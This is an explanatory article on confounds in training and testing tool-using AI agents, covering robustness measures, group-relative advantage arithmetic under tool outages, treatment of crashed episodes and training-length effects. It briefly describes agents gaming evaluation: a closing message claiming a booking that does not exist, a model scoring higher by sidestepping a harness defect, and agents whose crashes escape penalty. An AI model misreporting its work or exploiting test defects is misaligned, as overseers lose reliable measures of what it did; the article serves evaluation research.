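# Confounds in the training and evaluation of tool-using AI agents

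## What it means to say that an agent is robust to tool failures

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns by calling external programs, or tools, and reading what they return. Tools include search engines, databases, code interpreters and airline booking systems. They can fail because a server takes too long to respond, a company retires a service or a cache returns an outdated price. An agent is robust to tool failures to the extent that it still completes its tasks when they occur. Testing this always involves comparing working tools with failing ones, and often comparing agents with different training. These comparisons can mislead when something else also differs.

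### One episode and its parts

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking to the next day. The model calls a tool to look up the booking, then calls the flight search, which returns a timeout message after thirty seconds instead of a list of flights. The model calls the search again, receives the list, picks a flight, calls the tool that changes bookings, and tells the customer that the flight has been moved. This is one episode, which is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the prompt to the final state. The trajectory is the record of the episode, including every call and reply.

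The harness is the software that runs the agent. It passes on tool calls, returns the replies, limits the time or number of calls, and records and scores the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses separate names for the part that lets a model act and the part that runs and grades the test. A defect in either can change a score. The guide also warns against trusting the agent's closing message. An agent may write that a flight is booked, but the task succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

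The timeout was a tool fault, meaning any wrong or missing response from a tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) used fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose, to create four kinds: a timeout, a tool that vanishes from the agent's list, a renamed parameter, and a returned value with the right type and shape but wrong content. The wrong value comes with no error message, so the agent has to infer from the content that the value is wrong.

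In the booking example, a second call was enough. If the flight search had stayed down all afternoon, every retry would have returned the same message. This would be an outage, a lasting tool fault that retrying the same call does not fix. The agent would need to find another route to the flight list or tell the customer that it cannot make the change. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds its tests around the difference between temporary faults and outages, because an agent that blindly repeats every failed call looks robust whenever the fault clears by itself. A crash of the machine running the agent is an infrastructure error, a failure of the machines or services around the agent that the agent did not cause. The agent often has no chance to respond to such an error.

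### How training changes an agent

Much of the work on robustness concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning. The training software draws a batch of tasks, and the model attempts them. A grader gives each attempt, called an episode, a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The software then adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-reward episodes more probable and the behaviour in low-reward episodes less probable. The adjusted model attempts the next batch, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps.

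"Well-scored" needs a standard of comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap one under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and much agent training now builds on it. In group-relative training the model attempts the same prompt several times, and each episode's score counts only relative to the others in its group. If *n* episodes earn the rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of episode *i* is

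Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread around their average. A positive advantage strengthens the behaviour in the episode and a negative one weakens it.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, used groups of five episodes. If two of the five succeed, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of +1.22 and each failure one of −0.82. If only one succeeds, it gets +2.0 and the four failures get −0.5 each, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all five fail, the standard deviation is zero and can't be used as a divisor. The usual convention is then to set every advantage to zero, so the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update.

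Plain GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole episode. If an agent recovers from a timeout but then misreads a list of flights, training will weaken both the recovery and the misreading. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each tool call its own credit. Jayadas and colleagues follow the common practice of excluding the text that tools return from the training objective, since the model did not write it. An error message therefore influences what the model does next, but training adjusts only the model's own words and calls.

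The same experiment illustrates the terms used to compare training runs. Jayadas and colleagues compared three reward rules to find which produces the best search agent. Each rule is an arm, one of the conditions that an experiment compares. They ran each arm with three seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, here the order of the data and the sampling of episodes. Runs of the same arm with different seeds are repeats. Every ten steps they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training. The nine runs ended at different lengths, so for the main comparison they picked the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps, which all nine had completed. Otherwise, longer runs would have had more training and more checkpoints to pick from.

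### Three measures that can disagree

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, treats robustness as how much performance changes under tool failures, rewordings and other disturbances. Someone choosing an agent may care more about how well it performs under those conditions than about how much its performance changes. Three measures are useful. Success under faults is the share of tasks that the agent completes while its tools are failing. The robustness gap is success without faults minus success with faults, on the same tasks. Retention is success with faults divided by success without faults.

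| Agent | Success without faults | Success under faults | Robustness gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.75 |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.80 |

A is the better choice for tasks with failing tools, because it completes sixty in a hundred and B completes forty, even though B has the smaller gap and the better retention. The gap measures how many more tasks each agent would complete if the tools worked, which is twenty in a hundred for A and ten for B.

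The gap between an agent's scores with and without faults can make weak agents look more robust than they are, because an agent that completes few tasks without faults has few to lose. On 114 customer-service tasks in telecoms, Chen and colleagues found that faults lowered the small model Qwen3-4B's score from 21.1% to 19.3% and the much larger MiniMax-M2.5's from 91.2% to 71.1%. Under faults, the larger model still completed more than three times as many tasks as the small one. The small model's loss may be due to chance, which alone moves scores on sets of this size by five to seven points.

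Gap and retention can also rank models in opposite orders. On 200 function-calling tasks, the same small model fell from 31.5% to 13.5%, and MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 81.5% to 54.5%. The small model has the smaller gap (18 points against 27) but much worse retention (0.43 against 0.67).

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure fault robustness by retention, capped at 1. Because of the cap, an agent unaffected by faults would average a little below 1 over many tests. Luck sometimes makes an agent score higher with faults than without, as when Qwen3-8B completed 19 of 50 airline tasks with faults and 16 without in the tests of Chen and colleagues. The cap lowers that retention from 1.19 to 1, while a drop caused by bad luck counts in full.

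A claim of robustness always concerns particular faults at a particular rate, and a robustness score means little without both. Chen and colleagues' untrained model completed 21.6% of a set of retail tasks when each tool call had a 60% chance of being left undisturbed, and 53.2% when that chance was 95%.

The fault-free condition needs the same care. If the tools are live services, it includes any failures that happened that day. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by answering every tool call from static files. Agents also vary between runs without faults. Kraishan counted a recovery when an agent ended in the same state as in its own fault-free run. This happened in 59.6% of trials after a timeout, but two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time. Of the four faults, only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

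### Robustness beyond ordinary skill

Researchers in image classification ran into the problem of agents A and B some years earlier. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on images that differ from it. In their example, one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new photographs and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second classifier's lead shrinks from ten points to one.

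Their remedy rests on a regularity. Among models without any special training for robustness, accuracy on the standard photographs predicted accuracy on several of the new sets very closely. So they fitted a curve through those models. Writing β(x) for the accuracy on the new photographs that the curve predicts for a model with standard accuracy x, they defined effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the standard set)

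A model on the curve has ρ = 0, however accurate it is, while one above the curve is more robust than its ordinary accuracy explains.

The equivalent for agents is to compare each agent's success rate under tool failures with that of other agents that do equally well when tools work. Suppose that agents with 80% success typically drop to 55% under a given set of faults, and agents with 50% typically drop to 42%. Then A is five points above expectation and B is two points below, so A is more robust despite its larger gap. A different baseline could reverse this ranking, and estimating the baseline takes more than two agents. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 ordinary models, and they cautioned that for other kinds of shift the baseline may depend on more than accuracy, such as a model's architecture.

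A high ρ is also not enough to recommend a training method, because a method can lift a model above the curve by reducing its ordinary accuracy more than its accuracy on the new set. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new set with the method minus its accuracy there without it. The two measures differed for models trained against adversarial examples (images that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier). On one set of video frames, these models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for those with one common architecture.

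### Being robust and knowing why

Taori and colleagues call standard accuracy a confounder. A confound is a second difference between the compared conditions that could produce the result by itself. Kraishan reports one in the fault-injection data. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they treated a faulty reply as a problem and in 55.7% of the trials where they did not, but the two groups of trials also differed in the kind of fault. Silent wrong values were the hardest fault to notice and one of the easier ones to survive, so they added many recoveries to the second group. With the kind of fault held fixed, the odds of recovery were about one and a half times as high when the agent noticed the fault. Part of that advantage came from differences in how often each model noticed faults. With the model held fixed too, the remaining advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

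An artefact is a result caused by a confound or measurement error rather than by the property claimed. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that scored higher than its predecessor on database tasks. The newer model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. After an engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

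Suppose a team is training a search agent when the search service goes down for some hours, and the team extends the run to make up for the lost time. In a final test with injected faults, the agent does better than one from a second run, which had no outage and stopped on schedule. The extension is a confound, because longer training may raise success with and without faults alike, so the better result does not show that the outage taught the agent to cope with failing tools. The difference could also be due to chance, because each arm has only one run and the two runs may have had different seeds.

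Whether the agent is robust and what made it robust are separate questions. A fair test of the final checkpoint can answer the first, whatever happened during training, provided that both agents face the same tasks and the same fault schedule, the list that fixes which tool events fail in an episode. Answering the second requires training runs that differ only in the outage. A company that only wants to deploy the better agent needs just the first answer, but a team that plans to switch off its own search service during the next run, hoping for the same benefit, also needs the second.

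A confound in training can thus make the second answer wrong while the first is still correct. An error in the test is more serious because it can make the first answer wrong too. In the database case, the actual improvement was much smaller than the scores had indicated, so there was less to explain.

Published results often answer the first question better than the second. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on episodes with faults, with hints about recovery in the prompt, and then tested it without the hints. Under faults it completed 26.4% of unseen tasks, up from 20.1% before training. Success without faults barely changed, from 64.3% to 64.5%, so a general gain in skill probably doesn't explain the improvement. They repeated the test with five seeds, which vary the faults and the agent's sampling, but, as they note, they trained each model only once. The results are therefore reasonable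 evidence that this particular model copes better with faults than it did before, but weaker evidence that repeating the training would produce another six-point gain. A second model, Qwen3-8B, did gain about four points.

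## How tool outages during training change what an agent learns

Suppose the airline agent runs eight training episodes that start from the same request to move a booking. In all eight, the agent looks up the booking, searches for flights and picks a suitable one. Seven episodes end with a changed booking and earn a reward of 1. In the eighth, the booking service stops responding at the last step and every retry fails. The grader finds the old booking in the database and gives 0. The agent did nothing wrong, but the training software uses only the reward, which doesn't reflect that.

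### How one failure enters the update

The mean reward of this group is 7/8, or 0.875. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, calculates the advantages for a grader that wrongly fails one of eight correct episodes, and the arithmetic for an outage is the same. The standard deviation is √0.125, about 0.354, so the failed episode gets an advantage of

(0 − 0.875) / 0.354 = −2.47

and each of the other seven gets (1 − 0.875) / 0.354 = +0.35. (This is the sample standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1. Some training software divides by *n*, which gives −2.65 and +0.38.) Without the outage all eight episodes would have earned 1 and every advantage would have been zero. The whole update from this group is therefore an artefact of the outage.

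The advantage of −2.47 applies to the whole failed episode, including the correct lookup and the correct search. The damage is limited because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If all eight episodes began with an identical lookup, the seven pushes of +0.35 cancel the one push of −2.47. The net penalty falls on whatever set the failed episode apart, such as the wording of a call or the order of the steps. Only the failed episode contains retries, so nothing in the group offsets the push against them, and the agent becomes a little less likely to retry after an error.

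Even rare false failures reach many groups. If each correct episode has a chance *q* of a false failure, independently of the others, then the chance that a group of *n* correct episodes ends up with mixed rewards is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − qⁿ

If each successful episode has an independent probability *q* of being marked as a failure, the chance that a group of eight successes contains at least one false failure, and so carries a false signal, is 15% when *q* is 2%, 34% when it is 5%, and 57% when it is 10%. Sakib trained a two-billion-parameter model in a simulated back office, where it handled orders, refunds and support tickets, and turned 10% of the correct results into failures. Of the 3,726 groups in which all eight episodes had succeeded, 2,080 (55.8%) carried a false signal.

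These false signals did little lasting harm. Models trained on them completed an average of 88.0% of the test tasks across three runs, compared with 89.9% across two runs for models trained on correct rewards. The difference may well be due to chance, since repeating one run on a different type of accelerator changed its average validation score by five points.

The harm was small because the false failures were random. A behaviour that succeeds 80% of the time earned a reward 72% of the time, and one that succeeds 50% of the time earned a reward 45% of the time, so the better behaviour still earned more reward. False failures that affect all behaviours equally make the learning signal weaker and noisier, but on average they don't change its direction. This is strictly true only when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, because that division can shift the average update somewhat.

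Tool faults can add a lot of noise to the rewards an agent is trained on. When Sakib made a quarter of the tool calls fail, 33% to 38% of the variation in reward between episodes of the same task came from which faults each episode happened to encounter. By the end of training, the share was 44% to 53%. An early version of the same simulator gave only 3%, so the figure depends heavily on the faults and the tasks. Sakib also tried giving all eight episodes in a group the same faults, which removes this source of variation from the comparison between them.

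### When only some behaviours meet the outage

An outage differs from a random grading error in one important way: it hurts only the episodes that call the broken tool. Take an invented example. An agent answers questions and can either call a search tool or answer from memory. If it calls the tool, it succeeds 80% of the time when the tool works and 30% of the time when the tool is down. If it answers from memory, it succeeds 50% of the time in either case. Let *d* be the share of episodes in which the tool is down. Then

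success when calling = 0.8(1 − d) + 0.3d = 0.8 − 0.5d

Calling the tool succeeds 50% of the time, the same as answering from memory, when the tool is down in 60% of episodes (*d* = 0.6). Calling gains 30 points over memory when the tool works and loses 20 points when it is down, so three episodes with a broken tool offset two with a working one. When the tool is down more often than that, answering from memory earns more, and training makes the agent call the tool less often. At 70%, for instance, calling succeeds 45% of the time.

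If these conditions last long enough, the agent stops calling the tool. It then completes 50% of its tasks whether or not the tool works, so its robustness gap falls from 50 points to zero and its retention rises to 1. Its success rate rises from 30% to 50% when the tool is down but falls from 80% to 50% when the tool works, and neither the gap nor the retention reflects that loss.

The 60% applies to the stretch of training in which the outage happens, not to the whole run. An outage that lasts five steps of a hundred affects only 5% of the run, but *d* may be 100% during those steps. A short outage may not remove the habit of calling, and once the tool recovers, calling earns more reward again and the habit can return. But the agent must still call the tool now and then for this to happen. If it calls in only 1% of episodes, about 8% of groups of eight contain any call (1 − 0.99⁸), and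 the other 92% provide no evidence that calling has become worthwhile.

To learn to avoid a tool, an agent also needs an alternative that sometimes earns a reward. The search agent can answer from memory, but the airline agent cannot change a booking without the booking service. If that service is down for a whole group, all eight episodes earn 0, and the group uses computing time without changing the agent.

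### Telling avoidance from a fallback skill

The search agent could do better than always calling or never calling the tool by calling it first and answering from memory only if the call fails. If the failed call does not mislead it, the agent succeeds 80% of the time with a working tool and 50% of the time with a broken one.

| Behaviour in the invented example | Success, tool working | Success, tool down | Robustness gap |
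|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the tool | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Never calls the tool | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Calls, and answers from memory if the call fails | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The agent with the fallback does at least as well as the other two in both conditions, yet its gap is 30 points and the avoiding agent's is zero. The model can learn the fallback during training only if it sometimes tries it and gets some sign that the tool has failed, such as an error message. A stale price with no message is much weaker evidence of failure.

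Taking a tool away can also teach an agent a skill it did not have before. Suppose a small model learns to solve arithmetic puzzles with a calculator, and its trainers then switch the calculator off in a growing share of episodes. Early in training, the calculator helps the model reach correct answers and earn rewards that it would seldom get alone. Later, the model can earn a reward only by doing the arithmetic itself. If its success rate keeps rising after the calculator is removed completely, access to the calculator cannot explain the further improvement.

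This model may also call a working calculator less often than before because it needs the tool less. A falling call rate is therefore ambiguous on its own. The agent has probably learned to avoid a tool it still needs if its success rate with the tool working also falls, and to do part of the tool's work itself if that success rate holds steady.

An agent's success rate with the tool switched off can rise during training even if the agent learns no new skill. In the invented example, the rate rises from 30% to 50% when the agent stops calling the tool, but the original agent could already answer 50% of the questions from memory when it did not call. Training made the agent answer from memory more often without changing what it remembered. To detect a new skill, evaluators have to make the earlier checkpoint answer without calling the tool and compare the later checkpoint with that result.

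Counting retries per failed call helps to separate the cases further. A count per episode would make an agent that never calls a tool, and so never retries, look like one that sensibly gives up on a dead service after one more attempt. Counting retries separately for brief faults and outages also helps. An agent that has learned something useful keeps retrying after a brief timeout and changes course when the errors continue, whereas one that has only learned that retries go unrewarded gives up in both cases.

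### What failing environments did to real training runs

A faulty training environment is easy to mistake for a faulty algorithm. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes a coding agent whose early training runs often crashed or improved only slowly. The team first blamed the reinforcement learning algorithm and put considerable effort into tuning it and trying variants. They later audited a sample of early episodes and found that about 16% contained at least one failure of the sandbox, the isolated container in which the agent runs its commands.

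Much of the wrong sandbox feedback came from two causes. Large container images filled the machines' disks to about 95%, which set off almost constant clean-up and slowed the sandboxes so much that 6% to 7% of episodes timed out. A separate bug gave some graders the wrong system settings and corrupted the verdict on 6% to 7% of samples. The worst failures left the agent with empty replies for about forty steps in a row. The team fixed most of these problems and cut the rate of wrong feedback from about 16% to below 2%. Training collapses became roughly ten times rarer.

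This before-and-after comparison had no control run. The team was also adding training data and new forms of supervision while it tracked down the faults, so the repairs may not account for all of the improvement. The figure of −2.47 does not carry over to the newer agent, because its algorithm, PPO, compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. A false zero still counts against the episode, though. The team measured how stable training was, but did not test whether the agent copes better or worse when its tools fail.

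In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that unstable servers had a large effect on final scores. They trained a model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. Their runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks before they stabilised the servers, and comparable training afterwards reached 73% to 74%. They could not determine how much of the improvement came from fewer false failures rather than fewer lost episodes. A comparison of two training methods would mean little if one had run before the servers were stabilised and the other after.

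Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, came closer to a controlled experiment. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent uses six search tools to plan trips within a budget and other constraints. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. Only this chance changed between runs, from 0% to 10%. Up to 5%, the final success rate changed little. At 10%, training became slower and more erratic, and the final success rate dropped clearly.

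Even a low failure rate per call disturbs many episodes. The successful demonstrations that Wu and colleagues collected for this benchmark used about nine tool calls each. At that length, a 5% failure rate per call disturbs 37% of episodes, and a 10% rate disturbs 61%. The faults were easy to overcome, though. Each call failed independently, so a repeated call would have worked at least 90% of the time, regardless of the error message.

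Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of successful episodes to learn from. This is plausible because, with rewards of 0 and 1, a group of episodes produces an update only if some succeed and others fail. For a group of *n* episodes with success rate *p*, the chance of this is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. If faults cut the success rate on a task from 20% to 5%, the share of groups of eight with mixed results falls from 83% to 34%. The actual rewards in this experiment also gave some credit for partly correct plans, which reduces the effect. Tool avoidance is a less likely explanation, because TravelPlanner rejects any plan with details that are not in its database, and an agent that skips the searches has little chance of getting them right.

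This experiment tested every model with working tools. The result therefore shows how much tool failure there can be in training before ordinary performance suffers, but not whether any of the models became robust to faults. The model trained with 10% failures might lose more or fewer tasks than the others when tools fail. Testing the same checkpoints with tool failures would answer this.

Outside such experiments, nobody sets the failure rate, and it can differ widely between runs. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that supplies sandboxes for agent training at Amazon. In one campaign of 39 training runs, 69.5% of the recorded attempts to start an agent session obtained a sandbox, counting retries as new attempts. Nearly all the failures occurred in 12 runs that met incidents in which the cluster could not admit new sandboxes. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of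 attempts succeeded. If two arms of an experiment run in different weeks, one may train through an incident that the other misses.

### What to do with a failed episode

When an outage interrupts an episode, the team must choose whether the training software repeats the failed operation, gives the episode a reward of zero, or leaves it out of the update. The table gives the resulting advantages for two groups of eight episodes, assuming the interrupted episode would otherwise have succeeded. The "loss" is the quantity from which the software computes the update.

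| Treatment of the interrupted episode | Seven correct, one interrupted | Four correct, three wrong, one interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Retry, and the retry works | all eight 0 | correct +0.72, wrong −1.21 |
| Score it as zero | correct +0.35, interrupted −2.47 | correct +0.94, wrong and interrupted −0.94 |
| Score it as zero, but leave it out of the loss | correct +0.35 | correct +0.94, wrong −0.94 |
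| Remove it before computing advantages | correct 0 | correct +0.80, wrong −1.07 |

Retrying is the best option when it is safe, because a successful retry recovers the true reward. Grading is usually safe to retry, since the grader can run the same tests on the same files again. Repeating one of the agent's own commands is riskier. A command that timed out may already have partly run, and a second attempt might charge a customer twice. For this reason, Yan and colleagues' service sends each command only once.

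Retrying cannot fix some failures. Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference solutions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, under different execution conditions. The verdict changed for fifteen solutions, including eleven whose verdict changed when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. If a training run blocks the network, solutions like these eleven will fail every time.

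Retries by the harness also hide brief faults from the agent, so it gets no practice in handling them. This is sensible if a team only wants clean rewards, but the agent may not encounter a timeout until after deployment.

If the retries run out, the software can discard the crashed episode or replace it with a fresh one. Either choice skews the training data towards short episodes, because longer ones are more likely to crash. With a 1% chance of a crash at each call, an episode of ten calls finishes 90% of the time and one of sixty calls only 55% of the time.

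In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train one model to write programs and another to write tests for them. If the sandbox fails, their software tries up to five times, waiting a minute between attempts, and then gives the affected samples a reward of zero. They describe this as harmless because all samples in a group get the same reward and so have an advantage of zero. This is reasonable in their system because the software bundles all the sandbox requests of a training step into one, so they tend to fail together.

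The same rule does harm when a failure affects only part of a group. If one of eight correct episodes is wrongly scored zero, it gets the −2.47 from the example at the start of this section. If seven are wrongly scored zero, the remaining episode gets +2.47 only because the failure missed it.

An outage that makes every episode in a group fail is harmless only if the algorithm compares those episodes with each other, as GRPO does. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) train agents with GRPO and also with a version of PPO in which the advantage is the reward minus a learned prediction of it. With this version of PPO, if the predicted reward is 0.7 and an outage gives eight episodes a false reward of zero, each episode gets an advantage of −0.7, and training makes everything the agent did in them less likely.

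The lowest reward can also be below zero. When Pu and colleagues trained a software-repair agent, they gave −0.2 to episodes that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch, and 0 to episodes with a wrong patch. Under such a rule, a crash that the agent did not cause would score lower than a wrong patch unless the software removed that episode first.

**Leaving the episode out.** It matters whether an episode is removed before or after advantages are computed. Wu and colleagues exclude overlong episodes from the loss but keep their rewards in the group's statistics. That is defensible because the agent is usually responsible for an episode's length. Doing the same for an outage would remove the affected episode's advantage of −2.47 but leave the seven undeserved advantages of +0.35. Song and colleagues avoid this by removing episodes with explicit sandbox failures, such as connection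 errors, before computing any advantages.

Removing episodes also biases training if the agent can influence which ones are removed. A removed episode has no effect on the update, whereas a wrong answer in the mixed group above has an advantage of about −1. Training therefore discourages wrong answers but not crashes, and crashes may become more common if the agent tends to crash on difficult tasks. Song and colleagues also discard episodes whose record splits into too many branches, which usually means that the agent or the system got stuck in repeated or failed generation. If the agent was at fault, discarding the episode means that training does not discourage the behaviour that caused the problem.

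Pu and colleagues try to treat failures caused by the agent differently from those caused by the server. If the agent writes an infinite loop or uses up its own memory allowance, the episode gets a zero like any other failure. If the server classifies the fault as server-side, for example because a process died or another episode on the same machine used up the memory, the software quarantines the episode. It does this before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, so neither a false reward nor the interrupted text enters the update.

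The cause of a failure is hard to identify because the agent runs arbitrary code on the same machines as its environment, and that code can produce nearly every failure that the infrastructure can. A crashed process looks the same whether a hardware problem or the agent's code killed it. An agent's program can also use up the shared memory and finish normally, while causing a different episode to crash. Pu and colleagues limit the memory of each worker process to reduce such interference, but they describe their method of attributing failures as a heuristic and know of no way to make it exact.

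Attributing an agent's crash to the server removes the episode and makes the agent look better than it is, while attributing a server's crash to the agent again records a false failure. Some faults produce no error for the server to attribute. An early version of Yan and colleagues' service could report a failed command as successful when the status message arrived in two pieces, and their records do not show how often this happened.

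Pu and colleagues did not log how many episodes they quarantined, so the size of any bias in their results is unknown. They suggest that other teams could check for bias by training again with every quarantined episode scored as a failure and measuring how much the result changes. In a comparison of two arms, the number of episodes removed from each would be just as informative. If one arm lost 2% of its episodes and the other 15%, the two agents learned from differently selected data, even if both teams followed the same rule.

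## Training length, restarts and accidental changes to a run

An arm that loses 15% of its episodes to an outage gets less training than an arm that loses 2%, unless the team compensates for the difference. Each way of compensating equalises one quantity but leaves another unequal. Suppose a team plans 200 optimiser steps for each arm, where each step updates the model once after 256 episodes (eight attempts at each of 32 prompts). In each cell below, the first number is for the arm that loses 2% and the second is for the arm that loses 15%.

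| Treatment of lost episodes | Optimiser steps | Episodes learned from | Episodes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 200 and 200 | 50,200 and 43,500 | 51,200 and 51,200 |
| Replace them with fresh ones | 200 and 200 | 51,200 and 51,200 | 52,200 and 60,200 |
| Leave them out and extend the second arm | 200 and 231 | 50,200 and 50,300 | 51,200 and 59,100 |

A paper could describe any of these rows as giving both agents the same training.

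### What "the same training" can mean

Two training runs with the same number of steps can use different amounts of computing time. On the TravelPlanner benchmark, Wu and colleagues compared plain GRPO with ARPO, a variant that starts extra branches in the middle of an episode when the model seems uncertain. Both used the same prompts and settings. With a three-billion-parameter model, GRPO took 176 GPU hours and completed 48.2% of the test tasks, while ARPO took 273 hours and completed 47.5%. In ARPO's time, GRPO could have run for about 240 steps instead of 155. With the smallest model, ARPO completed 37.5% of the tasks and GRPO completed 30.1%, but ARPO used 19% more computing time. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gap GRPO would have closed with the same number of hours.

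Matching the number of tasks raises a similar problem. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on code repair, Linux terminal work and office tasks such as email and scheduling, all in one run, and compared it with a model trained only on the office tasks. With the same number of office tasks, the mixed run peaked at 80.3% on an office benchmark and the office-only run at 76.5%. This comparison suits a team that has few office tasks and wants the most out of them. But the mixed model also trained on code and terminal tasks, so it had more training in total, which alone might explain its higher score.

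The same team also made a comparison that nearly matches total resource use. Three specialist models, one for each kind of task, together used 1.82 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 13,091 compute hours. The mixed model used 1.85 billion tokens and 12,572 hours. It averaged 68.4% on three benchmarks, against 64.3% for the specialists. Each specialist could use its own best checkpoint, while the mixed model had to use one checkpoint for all three benchmarks. This favours the specialists, so it cannot explain the mixed model's lead. Both totals include about 1.0 billion tokens and 3,993 hours for the same initial screening of the tasks. The rest of each token count covers only what the models wrote in episodes that entered training, not tool replies or discarded episodes.

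Restarts make training steps even harder to count. If a run crashes at step 150, resumes from a checkpoint saved at step 140 and finishes at step 200, the machines have done 210 steps but the log ends at 200. Besides the model, the resumed run needs the optimiser's running averages of past updates and the sampler's record of which tasks come next. Losing the averages changes the size of the run's steps, and losing the record makes it repeat some tasks and skip others. Zhang and colleagues save both, along with the random state and the queue of finished episodes. Unfinished episodes start again from the beginning.

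### How length alone changes the result of a fault test

The simplest effect of longer training is to improve general ability. If an agent always keeps 80% of its successes when tools fail, and longer training raises its success rate without faults from 50% to 60%, its success rate under faults rises from 40% to 48%. A team that looked only at success under faults would report a gain of eight points, even though the agent's retention has not changed and its robustness gap has grown from 10 points to 12.

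Longer training can also change how an agent reacts to errors, even if its tools never fail. Agents get error messages for their own mistakes, such as misspelling a file name. If episodes with a corrected second attempt earn more reward, training strengthens the habit of trying again, which also gets the agent past a brief timeout. The 31 extra steps in the table above could therefore produce behaviour that the agent appears to have learned from the outage.

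Agents may also take more turns as training goes on. Zhang and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 200 steps. Between the first twenty steps and the last twenty or so, its average episode grew from 47 turns to 62 on code repair, and from 77 to 111 on tasks that ask for a new software feature. Each turn makes one tool call, so if every call had a 1% chance of failing, the share of feature-writing episodes with at least one fault would rise from 54% to 67%. The later checkpoint would face a harder test at the same fault rate. It might also recover more often, if it spends some of the extra turns checking its work. But an agent that averages 111 turns has little room for retries if the harness stops it at 120.

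An agent can get worse with further training. Zhang and colleagues tested this run every ten steps on four benchmarks. Each score peaked at step 130 or 150 and was lower at step 200, though still above the starting model's. The tools worked properly in these tests, so the scores measure ordinary ability. Testing the same checkpoints under one fixed fault schedule would show whether robustness to faults peaks at the same time.

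*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tracked image classifiers that had been pretrained on large datasets as they were fine-tuned on a particular task. Partway through fine-tuning, the models had effective robustness, meaning they did better on images from a shifted distribution than their ordinary accuracy predicted. By the end, this advantage had vanished. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore differ in effective robustness even though the training method is the same. It is not known whether agents' robustness to tool faults follows the same pattern, but the possibility is a good reason not to compare an early checkpoint of one arm with a late checkpoint of another.

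Tool use can also collapse during training. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of one checkpoint, with 256 episodes in every update. One copy trained on all four kinds of task in each update and stayed stable. The other trained on one kind at a time, in rotation, and by step 25 its reward on office tasks had fallen to zero as it failed to use its tools properly. They suspect that three updates in a row on other tasks changed the model's behavior so much that the older office episodes no longer matched it. An agent in this state fails with and without injected faults, so its robustness gap on those tasks is zero.

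### Better on the trained task, worse elsewhere

A training run can raise an agent's average score and still make it worse at tasks it was not trained on. The first stage of *Maco-RL* trained Qwen3.5-27B on office, code-repair and terminal tasks, and its overall score on five benchmarks rose from 43.6 to 54.2. On feature-writing tasks, which this stage did not include, the share of tests its code passed fell from 37.9% to 28.6%. The second stage added such tasks, and the share recovered to 39.9%. The 9.3-point fall is probably not due to chance, since Zhang and colleagues' 95% interval for the change over both stages extends only about five points either side.

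Wu and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when they varied the number of training prompts. They tested each model on travel planning, which it had trained on, and on seven sets of factual questions that it could answer with a Wikipedia search tool.

| Distinct training prompts | Approximate uses of each prompt | Success on travel planning | Average on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
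| 100 | 50 | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 49.9% | 35.0% |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 50.8% | 32.2% |

When the number of training prompts increased from 1,000 to 2,000, success on travel planning rose by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance on a test of 1,000 tasks. The average score on the other questions fell by 2.8 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that too much data makes the model over-optimise for the training task.

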